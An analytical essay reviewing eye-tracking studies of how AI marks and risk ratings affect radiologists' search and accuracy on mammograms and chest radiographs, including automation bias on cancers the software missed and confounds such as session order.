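To test whether AI marks make radiologists miss unmarked lesions, researchers need cancers that the software missed, and good software misses few. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read them without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. The software scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and rated the whole examination by its highest score. Radiologists saw this rating as soon as they opened the case but had to click a button to see the marks.

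With AI, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (P < .001). The radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%, P = .004) but stayed longer on the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, P = .006). Reading time did not change significantly (30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without). Gommers and colleagues concluded that the search had become more efficient.

### Efficient or narrow

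Lower coverage saves time and does no harm if radiologists skip plain fatty tissue, where a cancer would stand out even at the edge of vision. But they miss a cancer if they skip dense tissue that hides a faint asymmetry, and the coverage figure could be the same in both cases. Gommers and colleagues point out that experienced radiologists cover less of an image than inexperienced ones and still perform better. They also warn that lower coverage could make radiologists miss cancers that the AI has missed.

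Marked cancers cannot settle the matter, because the mark brings the radiologist's eyes to the cancer however little of the remaining breast they examine. Only unmarked cancers can show whether the skipped tissue mattered, and this experiment had few, if any. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, divides the results by the software's rating:

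| Software's rating | Women with cancer | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Women without cancer | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | – | – | 47 | 6% | 2% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 46% | 40% | 24 | 13% | 14% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 55% | 62% | 4 | 54% | 60% |
| Very high | 59 | 90% | 96% | 0 | – | – |

The software rated none of the 75 cancers as low risk. The four it rated as intermediate risk are the ones it came closest to missing, and radiologists recalled these slightly less often with AI. The whole drop comes from one woman, whom eight of the 12 radiologists recalled without AI and only four recalled with it. One case is too little evidence for a conclusion, but it shows how an intermediate rating might lead radiologists to decide against a correct recall.

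Radiologists missed cancer in 165 of 900 readings without AI and in 115 with it. The published percentages imply that search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors from about 94 to 81. Search errors did not increase even though the radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast with AI, but an increase was unlikely because the software pointed to nearly every cancer.

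The experiment also could not detect satisfaction of search in the usual sense. Twelve of the women had more than one malignant lesion, but the main results are based on whether the radiologist recalled each woman. A radiologist who accepted a mark on one lesion and overlooked another would still have been right to recall her.

### What a coverage figure measures

Gommers and colleagues calculated coverage by drawing a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around every fixation and measuring how much of the breast lay inside the circles. A brief fixation therefore counts as much as a long one. The result also depends on the radius chosen, as does the classification of missed nodules.

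The percentage also depends on the size of the monitor, and Gommers and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported higher coverage because they used smaller ones. On a screen about 70 cm wide, with four views of the breasts side by side, each circle covers a much smaller share of the tissue. Coverage of 11% therefore does not mean that the radiologists neglected the other 89% of each breast, and percentages can be safely compared only between readings in the same experiment.

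The proportion of cases with cancer may also affect how people search. Wolfe, in an editorial on the study quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, put the prevalence of cancer at about 0.4% in a North American screening population, compared with 50% in this test. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists who knew that the test contained an unusually high number of cancers may have searched more persistently than they would in a screening clinic, both with and without AI.

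### Before the marks appeared

Radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before clicking the button to show the marks and 4.7% afterwards (P < .001). Gommers and colleagues take this as a sign that showing marks only on request helps radiologists keep to their own way of searching.

These figures add up to 12.2%, more than the 9.5% covered in the whole reading, so radiologists must have looked at some tissue in both phases. If all three averages describe the same readings, they covered only about 2 percentage points of new tissue after clicking, and spent the rest of that phase on tissue they had already looked at. One would expect this if they used the marks mainly to check particular places.

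But the search before the click was also less complete than a full reading without AI, at 7.5% against 11.1%. The marks were not yet on the screen, so they could not have drawn the radiologists' eyes away from the rest of the breast. Perhaps the radiologists cut their search short because they could click to see the marks, or because they already knew roughly what to expect from the rating. Some of the gap would arise anyway, since a radiologist reading without AI does everything in one phase, including going back to check doubtful areas.

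An earlier experiment, described in an abstract from the optics society SPIE, found a similar "safety-net" effect. Fifty-two non-expert observers searched synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications. When they knew that computer prompts would follow, they covered significantly less of the image before the prompts appeared than when no prompts were coming. Radiologists may be more disciplined, but the result weakens the assumption that a second-reader display leaves the unaided search unchanged.

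Reading times suggest that the rating mattered too. With AI, radiologists spent 20.1 seconds on examinations rated low, down from 25.1 (P < .001), and 47.2 seconds on those rated medium-high, up from 36.7 (P = .006). Neither change shows in the overall average. In RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that a low score "likely reassured radiologists". The reassurance was useful here, because false recalls among the low-rated examinations fell from 35 to 10 in 564 readings, but it would do harm if the software gave a low rating to a cancer.

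### Ten readers and 14 missed cancers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, interpreted them again with a commercial program that marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The cases deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed, along with 26 that it had marked correctly. The software had also put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

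Of the 14 cancers that the AI software missed, the typical reader found about ten without AI (median sensitivity 71%) but only five or six with it (39%). Taib and colleagues chose these cancers because the software had missed them, not because readers had found them, so selecting cases on which readers had been lucky in the first round cannot explain the fall.

On the 14 normal cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The false marks seem to have reduced false recalls, contrary to what one might expect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled the woman when reading without AI, but only two did with it.

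A possible explanation is that a mark with a low score reassures the reader, because it shows that the software examined the suspicious spot and rated cancer unlikely. The Dutch results are consistent with this, because radiologists made slightly more false recalls on the four normal mammograms that the software had rated medium-high. On one of those, the number of radiologists who made a false recall rose from six to ten of the 12. Whether a reader mistakes a false mark for a finding may therefore depend on its score, though this inference rests on a handful of cases and two different products.

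The test contained far more software errors than a screening clinic would see. The program missed 35% of the cancers in it. Suppose that AI always lowers detection of the cancers it misses by 32 percentage points, as it did here, and raises detection of the others by 6 points, as it did for the highest-rated cancers in the Dutch study. The software would then have to miss about 16% of cancers before it did more harm than good:

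0.32 × m = 0.06 × (1 − m), so m = 0.06 / 0.38 = 0.16

These figures come from different readers and programs, so the 16% is only a rough guide. It does show that a large loss on missed cancers is compatible with an overall benefit.

### A small change in gaze

Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers partly to less searching. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes their view that "reduced search effort" and fewer pauses led to undetected lesions.

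Readers made only about 6% fewer fixations per second, or roughly one fewer in 30 seconds, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. The count probably leaves out many fixations. People usually make around three a second, and at 0.47 per second, each lasting about half a second, the readers' eyes would have been still for only a quarter of the time.

One fewer fixation could still matter if the missing one would have landed on the cancer. But a fixation rate measures how often the eyes come to rest, not where. A reader could ignore half of the breast without changing the rate, or search all of it at a lower rate. It would be better evidence of a narrower search if readers using AI never looked at cancers they had recalled in the first round.

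Average fixations also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but published accounts differ on which cases this involved. The researchers' meeting abstract links the change to the normal cases with false marks, while AuntMinnie links it to the missed cancers. Hall agrees with the abstract and quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that the shorter fixations point to "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. The abstract is therefore almost certainly right, and the shorter fixations are not evidence about why readers missed cancers.

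Taib and colleagues report that fixation behaviour changed only when the software was wrong. This is some evidence that readers were not simply bored or hurried in the second round, since boredom or hurry should have affected every case. But a change of this size could easily have been missed in the other groups, especially among the six normal cases without marks.

### How much a stricter threshold could explain

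With AI, readers recalled fewer of the missed cancers and fewer of the falsely marked normal cases. That would fit a higher decision threshold, as in the Type II results from the Iowa experiments. Taib and colleagues do not draw this inference from their figures, but it can be roughly tested.

On the falsely marked normal cases, recalls fell from 79% to 61%. On a bell curve, this corresponds to raising the threshold by 0.53 standard deviations:

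z(79%) − z(61%) = 0.806 − 0.279 = 0.527

If the readers had raised their threshold by the same amount for the missed cancers, their sensitivity would have fallen from 71% (z = 0.553) to 51% (z = 0.026). A uniformly stricter threshold could therefore account for about 20 of the 32 percentage points. The other 12 would have another cause, such as a narrower search or a failure to recognise what the software had not marked.

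The calculation treats medians as if they described a single reader, and it compares cancers without a mark on them to normal cases with marks. The software may have reassured readers about both, by leaving the cancers unmarked and by giving the normal tissue low scores. Readers would then have had no general reluctance to recall women. Their results on the 26 correctly marked cancers could not easily show whether they had one, because a correct mark encourages recall and would offset a stricter threshold.

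### Silence, or a mark somewhere else

Satisfaction of search may help explain the Nottingham result if the software marked normal tissue elsewhere on the mammograms with missed cancers, since those marks could have contributed to the misses. If the software marked nothing on those mammograms, the absence of marks probably reassured the readers, as in the study by Alberdi and colleagues.

Taib and colleagues write in their abstract that the software failed to highlight the correct area, which could mean that it left a mammogram unmarked or that it marked the wrong place. The program displayed marks for scores as low as 10, so some of the 14 mammograms may well have had a mark in the wrong place. Hall's advice to radiologists assumes the danger comes from a "clean" AI result, but that has not been established for these cancers. The drop of 32 points is good evidence that software errors influence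 experienced readers, but it is not yet evidence that a mark acts like a found abnormality.

A later experiment by the Dutch group, included in Gommers's 2026 thesis, comes closer to testing the effect of absent marks alone. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms under three conditions: without AI, with marks on request, and with marks shown immediately. Marks appeared only when the software's score was at least 43 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that scored below this threshold, which therefore had no marks anywhere, and many normal cases that scored at or above it.

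On these misleading cases, the area under the ROC curve was 0.383 without AI, 0.230 with marks on request and 0.213 with marks shown immediately. The areas were below 0.5 because the researchers chose cancers that the software classed as harmless and normal tissue that it classed as suspicious, and radiologists apparently judged them in much the same way. When a cancer was paired with normal tissue from this set, radiologists rated the cancer as more suspicious about 38% of the time without AI and 21% to 23% of the time with it.

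For cases the software had scored correctly, the area under the curve rose from 0.899 to about 0.97 with either kind of display. The radiologists' judgements therefore shifted towards the AI's output, whether it was right or wrong.

Showing the marks immediately made no significant difference overall. The area under the curve for all cases was 0.829 with immediate marks and 0.830 with marks on request (P = .89). But the radiologists saw the overall rating at once in both conditions, so if the rating swayed them, holding back the marks would not have helped. The result fits reassurance better than distraction, because a box has to be visible to distract. But the low figures combine two errors, trusting a low rating on a cancer and believing a mark on normal tissue, and do not show how much each contributed.

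### More coverage on chest radiographs

Marks do not always reduce coverage. Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so that 80% of the lesions had a correct box and 20% of the normal films had a false one. They told the radiologists both rates and instructed them to assess only the lungs.

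On the 96 films with a correct box, radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also kept reading for 4.9 seconds longer, moved their gaze about half a metre further across the screen, and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs (p < 0.001 for every measure). If a box ended the search, as finding an abnormality is supposed to, they should have read for less time and covered less of the lungs.

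The coverage figures (medians between 47% and 86%) look very different from those for mammography because Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lung that the gaze passed over or near, even if it did not stop there. But they measured coverage the same way with and without boxes, so the counting method cannot explain the increase.

Results from one of the three radiologists show that more coverage does not rule out harm. On correctly boxed films, this reader's median coverage rose from 47% to 53% with the software. But on the 12 films with a lesion and no box, the reader found eight lesions without the software and only two with it. The reader also accepted nearly every correct box, and was right about only two of the 12 normal films with false boxes, down from seven without the software. The other two radiologists between them found 15 unboxed lesions with the software and 12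 without it.

Matsumoto and colleagues also included 12 films on which a box marked normal tissue instead of the lesion. Comparing these with the 12 films without any box would separate the effect of a misplaced box from that of no box, which the Nottingham results do not do. Two radiologists had the same net scores on the misboxed films with and without the boxes, while the third did much worse with them. However, the scores seem to count two judgements per film, one about the lesion and one about the false box, so they do not show how many lesions each radiologist missed. The main gaze analysis covers only the correctly boxed films.

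### Which session came first

The mammography and chest results may conflict partly because of the order of the sessions. Coverage was lower in the second session in both studies, but Gommers and colleagues had every radiologist read without AI first, whereas Matsumoto and colleagues had every radiologist read with AI first. Taib and colleagues, who put the AI session second, found fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers in that session. People who have seen a set of images before may search them less thoroughly, even if they do not consciously remember them.

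The order of the sessions cannot explain all of these results. The Dutch radiologists read about as long in the second session as in the first, and they slowed down or sped up according to the software's rating. The chest radiologists reached boxed lesions sooner in their first session, when familiarity could not have helped them. If familiarity had any effect on detection, it should have made the British readers better at finding the missed cancers, but they became much worse.

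This problem is more serious for the gaze findings than for the accuracy findings, because the changes in gaze are smaller. Coverage fell by 1.6 percentage points and fixation rate by 0.03 per second, and a second look at familiar images might by itself produce changes of about that size. Having half of the readers start with AI would remove this doubt. Researchers would also need to include enough cancers that the software leaves unmarked, some in images with a mark elsewhere and some in images with no marks, and record whether readers looked at them.
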